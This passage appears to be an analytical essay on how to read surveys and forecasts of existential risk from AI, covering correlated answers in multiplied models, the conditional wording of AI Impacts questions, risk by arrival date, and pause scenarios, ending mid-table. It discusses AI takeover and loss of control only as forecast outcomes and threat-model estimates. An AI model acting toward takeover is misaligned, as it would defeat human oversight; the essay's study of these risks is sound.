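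In the comments, Froolow defended the result with a table of correlations between the answers to the six questions. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, and more of the correlation was positive than negative, which Froolow accepted as some evidence of a general factor of optimism. But most of the correlation seemed to involve the question about how hard alignment is. Froolow thought the conclusion would survive, since the pattern of many low-risk worlds remains even if one or two steps are merged with adjacent ones.

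Looking at the correlations one pair at a time understates their combined effect. Suppose the answers to each question have a standard deviation of half their average, and every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.2. Each pair then raises the average product by about 5% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Six questions make fifteen pairs, which together raise it by roughly 75%, before counting any links among three or more questions. With 42 respondents, a correlation must reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so a table of significant correlations could omit all fifteen. The actual increase in the mean was 80%, from 9.6% to 17.3%.

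Froolow's other defence was a shortened version of the model. It merged disempowerment with existential catastrophe, because the two might be inseparable, and merged the deployment of AGI with AGI gaining access to powerful inputs. With four values drawn instead of six, fewer of the synthetic worlds had a very low risk, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Because of the logarithm rule, that mean would have hardly changed whatever the correlation between the merged steps, so its stability is not evidence of independence. The fall in very-low-risk worlds is more informative, and it counts slightly against Froolow's headline claim.

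Froolow also ran the analysis on the experts alone and on Carlsmith's and the reviewers' numbers, and low-risk worlds were common each time. In the expert group and in an adjusted version of the reviewers' answers, 35–40% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, compared with about half in the full survey. The result therefore does not depend on one set of respondents, but these checks cannot test whether the answers are independent, because Froolow shuffled them each time.

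After running the commenter's test, Froolow estimated that ignoring correlation might be lowering the result by roughly 50%. Since people's estimates of AI risk differ by factors of ten or more, Froolow did not think this effect was clearly small enough to ignore or clearly large enough to invalidate the method. That seems fair for the mean. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is harder to assess, because it depends on the whole distribution of products, and for the unshuffled version Froolow published only the two averages.

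### Shared evidence or shared mistakes

The commenter who proposed the test also asked whether the correlation should be kept. People's answers may be correlated because the steps themselves are connected. If AGI is more powerful than most people expect, it may be harder both to align and to contain, and respondents who have noticed this will give high answers to both questions. Shuffling the answers discards that information.

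But answers can also be correlated because of how people answer surveys. Suppose that two steps each have a true probability of 50%, so the correct product is 25%. Half the respondents habitually answer 20 points too high, and the other half 20 points too low. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 49% for the first group and 9% for the second, an average of 29%. Shuffling the answers between respondents removes this correlation and brings the average back to 25%. Shuffling would not help if everyone erred in the same direction, for instance by forgetting to assume that the earlier steps had happened.

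In Froolow's data, the answer to this question changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. If the correlation came entirely from habits that cancelled out across people, the mean of 9.6% would be the better summary of the survey. If it came entirely from real connections between the steps, 17.3% would be better, and neither case supports 1.6%.

We can't use a correlation table to distinguish habitual gloom from real insight, since both make high answers go together. A record of past forecasts might help. If people who were right about one step, such as the incentives to build AGI, also turned out to be right about later ones, that would be a reason to keep each person's answers together when multiplying. The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn similarly argued that once Bjorn is wrong about the first stage, we should trust Bjorn less about the other five.

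## AI researchers' answers on extinction once human-level AI exists

Froolow's 42 respondents came from online communities that often discuss AI risk. AI Impacts, the research group that asked about HLMI, surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, a much broader population. It also asks for the risk in a single question, which avoids the problems of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. But in one of its main questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist without specifying when, so their own timelines affect their answers.

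### Who answered

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) adds the 2022 round.

In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors with recent papers at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17% of those it contacted) took part. In 2023 it added four more venues, wrote to every author it could reach and offered them $50 to take part, and 2,778 (15%) did. In 2016, 259 people answered the question about when HLMI would arrive, and the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

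AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, but it had not published them on its blog by mid-April 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Both answers are preferences about the pace of AI development, so they can't be used to update an estimate of the probability of extinction.

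With response rates this low, worried researchers could be overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress. It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median extinction estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. An excess of worried researchers is therefore unlikely to explain the median, but it could still have raised the mean, which depends heavily on very high answers.

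### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Every respondent in 2023 received the HLMI question, which begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

"Extremely bad" could include outcomes much milder than extinction. AI Impacts explains in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that it added two questions in 2022 to check whether respondents meant such outcomes. Both were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", caused by "future AI advances" in the general question and by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control question. In 2023 AI Impacts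 added a 100-year question, which is the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end, and gave each respondent one of the three at random. None of the three is conditional on HLMI arriving.

| Question | 2022: median, mean (answers) | 2023: median, mean (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI question, "extremely bad" | 5%, 14% (559) | 5%, 9% (2,704) |
| General question | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
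| Loss-of-control question | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| 100-year question | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

The 2016 survey included only the HLMI question, and the median probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. In 2023, the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more ranged from 38% on the HLMI question to 51% on the loss-of-control question.

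The median probabilities for the five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence don't form a complete forecast, because they add up to only 75%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong summary, lists them from best outcome to worst as 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The means are 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%, as each respondent's answers had to.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports a median of 2% for the outcome that includes human extinction. But AI Impacts notes in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang's team had reworded or altered many of the questions. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers became less worried after 2016 and more worried again by 2022.

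### What the HLMI assumption leaves open

The assumption settles whether HLMI arrives, but not when. Anyone who thinks that the risk depends on the date has to average over the possible dates, using their own timeline. If C is catastrophe and H is the arrival of HLMI at some point, the answer should be:

P(C | H) = sum over t of P(C | H arrives at t) × P(H arrives at t | H)

Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20% if HLMI arrives early and 4% if it arrives late. One gives early arrival a 20% chance and should answer 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4%, or 7.2%. The other gives it an 80% chance and should answer 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4%, or 16.8%. The second answer is more than twice the first only because the researchers disagree about when HLMI will arrive, but someone comparing the answers alone would conclude that they disagree about how dangerous it is.

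Two researchers can also give the same answer while disagreeing about both the arrival date and the risk at each date. Someone who gives early arrival an 80% chance, and puts the risk at 8.5% for early arrival and 2% for late arrival, would answer 7.2%, the same as the first researcher.

The answer is conditional on HLMI existing, so it excludes the possibility that HLMI never arrives. A researcher might give 20% to early arrival, 30% to late arrival and 50% to never. Given that HLMI will exist, the chances become 40% for early arrival and 60% for late, so with the same risks the answer is 10.4%. The unconditional probability of a catastrophe from HLMI is half that, 5.2%.

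The same averaging applies to anything else the question leaves open, such as takeoff speed or the societal response. Some surveys specify more of these details. For example, LEAP, a forecasting panel, asks about slow and rapid AI progress separately. The forecaster Eli Lifland has given a separate risk estimate for each arrival date.

### Borrowing someone else's timeline

Suppose "early" means before 2040, and a reader wants the probability that HLMI arrives before 2040 and causes a catastrophe. If another source gives an 80% chance of HLMI before 2040, the answer is 80% × 20%, or 16%, because both researchers put the risk from early arrival at 20%. Using the survey's 7.2% instead would give 5.8%, which is too low because the 7.2% mostly reflects the risk from late arrival.

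Starting from the other researcher's 16.8% gives 13.4%. This is closer because that researcher's timeline matches the borrowed one, but it is still too low because the 16.8% already partly reflects the lower risk from late arrival.

A reader who regards HLMI as certain might skip the multiplication and take 7.2% as the total risk. That would still be wrong if the chance of early arrival is 80%, because the total should then be 16.8%.

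This mistake is easy to make with real figures. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues report that by 2025 the median forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2031. Combining the Metaculus date with the survey's mean risk of 9% would apply a risk averaged over one group's timeline to another group's much shorter one, even though the two groups define the technology differently.

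Even the survey's own timeline may be the wrong one to use, because the answers depended on how the question was asked. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when AI Impacts asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when it asked about every *occupation*. People who estimated the probability of HLMI by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people who named the years for given probabilities put it 17 years away. We can't tell which of these timelines, if any, a respondent had in mind when answering the HLMI question.

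The answers also go out of date because they average over the timelines researchers held in October 2023. A respondent who now expects HLMI sooner may need to give a different answer, even if their view of the risk for each arrival date hasn't changed.

### The Future Fund's 15%

The Future Fund's 15% estimate, which Froolow set out to challenge, was conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. That condition is narrower than HLMI arriving at some point, but the estimate is still an average over decades of possible arrival dates.

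Carlsmith's original 5% estimate is a third of the fund's figure, but the two differ partly because Carlsmith's is unconditional, while the fund assumed that somebody had built AGI. A closer comparison is Carlsmith's estimate of about 10% if somebody can build the relevant systems by 2070 and there are strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith later raised the unconditional estimate to above 10%. If the 65% chance of feasibility stayed the same, the estimate given feasible systems would have risen above 15%, and the apparent threefold disagreement about the danger could disappear.

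The superforecasters put Carlsmith's whole scenario at 1% and catastrophe given AGI by 2070 at 6%, compared with the fund's 15%. The 6% is the better comparison, but it is not exact because it covered a wider range of catastrophes, while the fund asked only about losing control of AGI.

Someone who accepts the 15% conditional estimate and gives AGI by 2070 a 40% chance should multiply the two, which gives a 6% unconditional probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe. If rapid progress then raises their probability of AGI by 2070 to 90%, multiplying by the old 15% gives 13.5%, which may be too low. The same progress probably makes arrival in the 2030s more likely relative to the 2060s, so anyone who thinks early arrival is more dangerous should raise the 15% too. This progress may also be evidence about whose general picture of AI is right.

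### Do people with shorter timelines give higher risks?

If researchers roughly agreed that HLMI arriving early was more dangerous, those with shorter timelines would tend to give higher answers to the HLMI question. Grace and colleagues compare timelines and risk by region but not person by person. Respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The Asia-educated group's median on the three extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe.

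On the question that assumes HLMI, however, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region. The regional difference appears only in the questions that don't assume HLMI. People who expect HLMI sooner might also be more confident that it will arrive at all, which would raise their answers to those questions, but this could hardly double them unless researchers in the other regions thought HLMI quite unlikely ever to arrive. Researchers from different regions may also differ in many ways besides their timelines, so I put little weight on this comparison.

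The change between surveys is some evidence against a link between early arrival and higher risk. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. If respondents had thought early arrival more dangerous and changed none of their other views, their risk estimates on the HLMI question should have risen. Instead, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. But the two surveys had different participants, and between them OpenAI launched ChatGPT and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers could have lowered their risk estimates for every arrival date while still thinking early arrival more dangerous.

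Comparing individual answers would be much more informative, and Grace and colleagues have released the anonymized data. About 1,700 people gave usable HLMI timelines in 2023, and nearly all of them probably answered the HLMI question as well.

The survey also asked about takeoff speed. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then. Only about 300 people answered each question. Grace and colleagues report these medians separately from the extinction estimates, so we can't see whether people who expected a fast takeoff also expected catastrophe.

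### How wording changes the answer

The largest wording effect comes from an experiment that AI Impacts discusses in its *FAQ*. Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the extinction risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

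Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that its respondents meant chances as small as one in a million. Someone with that estimate would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many respondents entered far more than 5%. Grace also knew of only one observation of the effect. These are good reasons to think that respondents meant the numbers they typed, but the same people might still have given very different numbers if asked differently.

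Grace also argues that people who have thought more about AI's social impacts should have met more examples of small probabilities, yet they don't give lower answers. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for people who had thought little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about the topic because they are already worried, so this is weak evidence. On the HLMI question, one of their tables shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while another shows a median of 5% for those who had thought more. The two tables can't both be right if they describe the same people.

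The loss-of-control question is a cleaner test, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Extinction from an inability to control AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Grace (2022) called the same result in the 2022 survey "weirdly more". In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

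Each respondent saw only one of these questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as conditional, asking how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control advanced AI.

The 100-year limit had less effect. It lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and left the median unchanged. We would expect this from respondents who think HLMI will probably arrive well within a century.

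The estimates also depend on which outcome is being forecast. Karger and colleagues asked separately about human extinction by 2100, excluding disempowerment, and got a median of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of its respondents' 5% refers to literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

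Small additions can also turn a general question into a conditional one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University. The survey used AI Impacts' general question but added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the AI researchers. If people took "unimpeded" to mean that nobody would slow or stop AI, the question excluded some of the safer futures. We can't tell how much this contributed to the difference, because the audience also chose to attend the event, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the AI researchers.

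### When the conditional answer is no higher

In 2023, the median risk was 5% on both the HLMI question and the general question, but the mean was lower on the HLMI question, at 9% against 16.2%. One might expect higher answers on the HLMI question, because respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist.

A respondent can consistently give the same risk whether or not the question assumes that HLMI will arrive. If they are already nearly certain that it will arrive at some point, the assumption should barely change their estimate. Rounding can also hide a small difference. Someone who gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever arriving and a 5% risk if it does should give an unconditional risk of 4.5%, but would probably type 5%.

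A lower conditional answer is harder to explain. The unconditional risk has two parts:

P(C) = P(H) × P(C | H) + P(not H) × P(C | not H)

The overall probability of catastrophe can be higher than P(C | H) only if catastrophe is more likely when HLMI never arrives. Taken literally, the means would require an extreme version of this belief. Futures with HLMI can contribute at most 9 percentage points to the average risk, no matter how people's timelines and risk estimates are correlated, so at least 7.2 of the 16.2 points must come from futures without it. If respondents gave an average chance of 10% to HLMI never arriving, they would have to think catastrophe at least 72% likely in those futures. I doubt many researchers believe this.

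More likely, the two questions measured different things. On the HLMI question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them neutral or good, while the general question had a single blank for the probability of a catastrophe. Someone with no idea might put 20% in each of the five boxes but write 50% in the blank. Some respondents may also have counted permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". The lower figure is therefore not evidence that researchers think HLMI would make us safer, or that its arrival is irrelevant to the risk.

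### Rules for reading a conditional figure

- Check exactly what the question assumes. HLMI at some point, AGI by 2070 and "unimpeded" progress are different conditions.
- Check which outcomes count, and whether there is a deadline for the catastrophe as well as for the technology.
- Don't multiply the figure by another source's timeline. Use the same person's timeline for the same technology, or find estimates of the risk at each arrival date.
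- Before comparing a conditional estimate with an unconditional one, convert one of them using that forecaster's own probability of arrival.
- If the conditional estimate is no higher than the unconditional one, look at the wording and the answer format before drawing conclusions about what people believe.
- Look at the mean as well as the median. In these surveys the median hardly moved, even when the mean changed a lot.

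## Eli Lifland's estimates of catastrophe by arrival date

In September 2022, Lifland (posting as elifland, 2022) published a poll in *Forecasting thread* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It asked how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five periods. AI Impacts did not ask how the risk varies with the arrival date, and Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had. Lifland also gave a rough probability that AGI would arrive in each period.

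| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

The total matches Lifland's overall estimate of about 50%, but this only checks the arithmetic, because Lifland had that estimate in mind when choosing the five figures. The last period has the lowest risk but adds the most to the total, because in 2022 Lifland thought AGI was most likely to arrive then. The arrival chances add up to 100%, which excludes the possibility that AGI never arrives. The thread did not define AGI.

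### What a shorter timeline does to the total

The total risk is a weighted average of the estimates in Lifland's table, so it stays between 45% and 65% whatever timeline someone applies. Now that 2025 has passed, the highest possible total is 60%, which requires certainty that AGI will arrive before 2030. Moving probability from one period to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference in risk. For example, moving 30 percentage points from the period after 2060 to the late 2020s adds 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 percentage points.

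Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to arrival between 2025 and 2030, 35% to the 2030s, 10% to 2040–2060 and 5% to later dates. This timeline differs greatly from Lifland's, but it raises the total probability of catastrophe only from 50% to 57%.

Other people's risk estimates fall more steeply than Lifland's as the arrival date gets later. About 40 people voted on each question in Lifland's poll, which the two forums shared. Counting Daniel Kokotajlo once (he voted twice by mistake), their median risk falls from 87% for the earliest period to 34% for the latest. Metaculus also has a question based on the poll, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (Metaculus, 2022). The site labels its figures "My Prediction", so they may not be the community's medians. The last column below is invented to show an extreme case.

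| Risk if AGI arrives | Lifland | Poll median | Metaculus | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 87% | 50% | 90% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 74% | 50% | 70% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 65% | 28% | 40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 46% | 16% | 15% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 34% | 15% | 5% |
| **Total with Lifland's 2022 timeline** | 50% | 49% | 22% | 23% |
| **Total with the short timeline** | 57% | 66% | 37% | 51% |

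With Lifland's timeline, the poll medians give almost the same total as Lifland's own risks. With the short timeline, they give a total 9 points higher. Two forecasters who agree on the total can therefore still disagree about what the same news implies. In the invented case, the total more than doubles.

### Three kinds of surviving world

Lifland explained the gentle slope by dividing the 50% chance of survival into three parts. The first, 10 percentage points, covers cases where alignment turns out not to be very hard and common-sense precautions are enough, so extra time makes little difference.

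Another 20 points come from worlds where researchers solve a hard technical problem without much help from governments, probably by using weaker AIs to align stronger ones. Lifland thought time mattered most in these worlds, because it allows more technical work and lets the field grow. But a later arrival might leave researchers less time to study strong systems, and that time could be the most useful.

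In the remaining 20 points, technical work succeeds because coordination slows AI down and gives researchers more time with systems that are useful to study but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Lifland was unsure whether later arrival helps in this case, because developers who care less about alignment might be leading by then, which would make coordination harder. Lifland guessed that it helps slightly, partly because later arrival probably comes with more warning shots.

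So only one of the three routes clearly benefits from extra years. A forecaster who thought nearly all the chance of survival depended on slow technical work would have reason to give estimates of catastrophe that fall much more sharply with later arrival dates.

Lifland's timeline has since become much shorter. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland now works, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and moved Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

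Public lists of risk estimates now put Lifland's overall figure at about 35–40%. The lowest estimate in the 2022 table is 45%, so no timeline can produce that figure from the table. If the new figure refers to the same outcome, Lifland's risk estimates for at least some arrival dates must have fallen enough to outweigh the effect of the shorter timeline.

Lifland still has doubts about coordination. In *50* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he described writing *AI 2027*, a scenario with one catastrophic ending and one good one. The team tried for a while to write a good ending that would work even if alignment needed a long slowdown, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In the good ending they published, a slowdown of a few months happens to be enough.

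### Other reasons the risk might depend on the date

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research group Forethought compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for full automation of AI research. It concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower for the later dates, because society would have more knowledge and more people working on safety by then, and takeoff would probably be slower.

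If improvements to AI are difficult or expensive, human-level AI arrives later and progress after it is slower. A lower risk estimate for late arrival therefore already includes some of the benefit of slow takeoff.

Forethought also gives a reason why later arrival might instead carry more risk. Today's systems learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. If AGI arrives soon, developers will probably have built it with similar methods. By 2045 they may be using methods that make alignment harder, such as training systems from scratch to win strategy games.

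How risk changes with arrival date also depends on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The note gives its two authors' estimates of the chance that, if AI does not take over, fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. One gave 24%, 20% and 25% for the three dates, and the other gave about 20%, 14% and 20%. Both thought this risk was lowest at the middle date, because a fast takeoff makes a coup easier in the early case and China is more likely to lead in the late one. They stress that these are rough guesses, but someone who counts permanent rule by a tiny group as an existential catastrophe cannot assume that later is safer just because AI takeover becomes less likely.

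### McAleese's model of waiting

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, looks for the arrival date of superintelligence that would minimize existential risk from every source, not just AI. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could remove most other dangers, so a later arrival would leave humanity exposed to them for longer.

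McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take roughly 50 years. Using Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese finds that natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and other state risks together add about 0.003 percentage points a year. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait centuries to build superintelligence with little added risk.

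The risk from other new technologies is a better reason to hurry. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers total about 8% over a century. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, still small compared with the assumed gain from alignment research. But the danger might be concentrated in a few decades, and the research might have diminishing returns. McAleese therefore expects that at some point another year of waiting would do more harm than good.

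The chance of surviving a wait of t years, and then surviving the arrival of superintelligence, can be written as:

P(survival) = (1 − h)^t × (1 − a(t))

Here h is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, and a(t) is the risk from superintelligence if it arrives after t years. McAleese's rule is to wait as long as h is below about 1%, the yearly fall in AI risk, but the formula allows a higher limit at the start. Waiting a year lowers a(t) from 50% to 49%, which raises the second factor from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. Other dangers would therefore have to reach about 2% a year to cancel the benefit, because AI would otherwise have destroyed half of the worlds they destroy. The limit falls to 1% only as the risk from AI approaches zero.

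All of this depends on the one-point yearly gain, which McAleese calls very uncertain. Lifland's estimate of catastrophe falls by 10 points between arrival in the late 2020s and arrival in about 2050, or less than half a point a year, and some of that fall may not be due to extra research time.

### Froolow's race

In a second essay, Froolow again used a survey of the AI risk community and a version of Carlsmith's steps, but treated time differently. Froolow asked not only whether every step towards catastrophe happens, as Carlsmith does, but also whether something else happens first.

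The model has three possible outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as nuclear war. A program runs the simulation thousands of times, drawing the dates at random from survey answers. A run counts as an AI catastrophe only if that outcome comes before the other two. Froolow kept the probabilities of the individual steps fixed so that any change in the result would come from adding time.

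The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median date for catastrophe was 2054–2057, depending on the question, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe, although the medians alone suggest it would always come slightly too late. The fall in estimated AI risk overstates the gain in safety, because part of the removed probability goes to nuclear war, totalitarian rule and other disasters.

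Moving AGI's arrival from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the AI risk in the model. Froolow calculated from this that each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future, a tenth of McAleese's figure, but doubted that the model was good enough for such a calculation. Much of the difference comes from Froolow's starting risk, which is below 10%. Even removing all of it over 50 years would add less than 0.2 points a year.

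Froolow's model also assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step and that time is what limits them. If money or expertise limits them instead, a delay may achieve little unless it brings more of either.

### When one cause moves both dates

The chance that researchers solve alignment before AI causes a catastrophe also depends on whether the two dates are correlated. Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe in either 2040 or 2060, with equal chances, unless researchers have solved alignment by then. They will solve it in either 2045 or 2065, also with equal chances. If the dates are independent, there is a 25% chance that alignment comes first, because that happens only if the catastrophe would come in 2060 and the solution comes in 2045.

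Now suppose that faster research moves both dates. The possible pairs become 2040 with 2045, and 2060 with 2065. Each date has the same distribution as before, but the chance that alignment comes first drops from 25% to zero.

This correlation favors whichever event is more likely to come first. If the dates for solving alignment were 2035 and 2055 instead, catastrophe would have a 25% chance of coming first in the independent model and no chance if the dates moved together.

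Froolow's median for alignment is a few years later than the median for catastrophe. If the program draws the two dates separately, adding a common cause would probably raise the 6.7% back towards 9.8%. The size of the increase would depend on how the cause affects each date. AI that doubled the speed of all research would halve the wait for both outcomes and leave their order unchanged. AI that was better at building stronger systems than at aligning them would make catastrophe more likely to come first. Legislation and treaties might not speed up at all, which would make coordination less likely to succeed in the worlds where Lifland expects it to save us.

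### Late arrival and deliberate delay

Lifland asks how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in a given period, which is different from how dangerous it would be if people delayed it until then. Learning that AGI will arrive late is evidence that AI may be harder to build than it looked and that takeoff may be slower. Delaying AGI changes its arrival date without making it harder to build.

In a hypothetical example, two worlds are equally likely. In one, AGI is easy to build, arrives in 2030 and carries a 50% risk of catastrophe. In the other, it is hard to build, arrives in 2050 and carries a 20% risk. A table of risk by arrival date would show a fall of 30 points between 2030 and 2050. But if governments in the first world postponed AGI until 2050, it would still be easy to build. The extra 20 years of research might lower the risk to 40%, and governments would have to police a technology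 that was becoming cheaper. In that case, the delay would reduce the risk by 10 points, a third of the fall shown in the table.

Late arrival can also indicate higher risk. A commenter on Lifland's thread, who expected AGI soon, gave higher risks than expected for late dates. The commenter reasoned that, for someone with that timeline, AGI arriving in 2042 could mean that forecasters with longer timelines had been right, or that a frightening accident in 2025 had led to a ban that held until North Korea built AGI. The commenter thought a world with such a ban more dangerous than one where AGI was simply hard to build, because AI would be cheaper by then and takeoff faster.

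The blogger Scott Alexander works through a similar problem in *My AI Opinions* (2026). Alexander had estimated a 20% risk of catastrophe before considering a pause realistic, and now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one in time. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 60% gives 12%, but Alexander keeps the estimate at roughly 20%. Pauses are more likely in worlds that were already more hopeful, where progress is slow and warnings are plentiful, so a pause would often come where there was less risk to remove. A pause may also postpone the danger instead of ending it.

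Alexander separately gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a good pause if the US government decided to seek one today. For this estimate, Alexander assumes that only the government's attitude changes, deliberately leaving out the alarming events that would probably accompany such a change and might also make China more willing to agree.

Alexander sees more risk in waiting than McAleese does. Over a 30-year pause, Alexander puts the chance of humanity destroying itself at 5% with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. The combined risk is about 14%, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Alexander still thinks a 30-year pause would probably be worthwhile and a five-year pause clearly would be.

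A deliberate delay can also be safer than a late arrival, if people use the time well. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. In Lifland's poll, Kokotajlo had put the risk at 50% if AGI arrived between 2040 and 2060. He gave the two figures four years apart and they concern different levels of AI, but he evidently thinks the plan would reduce the risk much more than a late date alone.

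Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, reaches a similar view by comparing levels of effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. That 68-point range is more than three times the range in Lifland's table. But both the 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% apply to worlds where governments cooperated for a decade, and such governments would probably handle other problems better too. A treaty forced on less capable governments might provide the same ten years but reduce the risk by much less.

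## The LEAP panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress

About 40 forum users chose to answer Lifland's poll. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put a related question to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger group picked by its organizers. The institute launched the panel in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. In the ninth survey (Wave 9), it asked how likely AI would be to cause a global catastrophe if progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid.

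### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel after three waves, when it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts give written reasons for their forecasts. They earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy.

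People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI catastrophe, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave their answers less weight, the results hardly changed. But the first three waves were about AI progress, science and adoption, and such ties may matter more for a question about catastrophe.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey, used the same three scenarios and summarized them roughly as follows.

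| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
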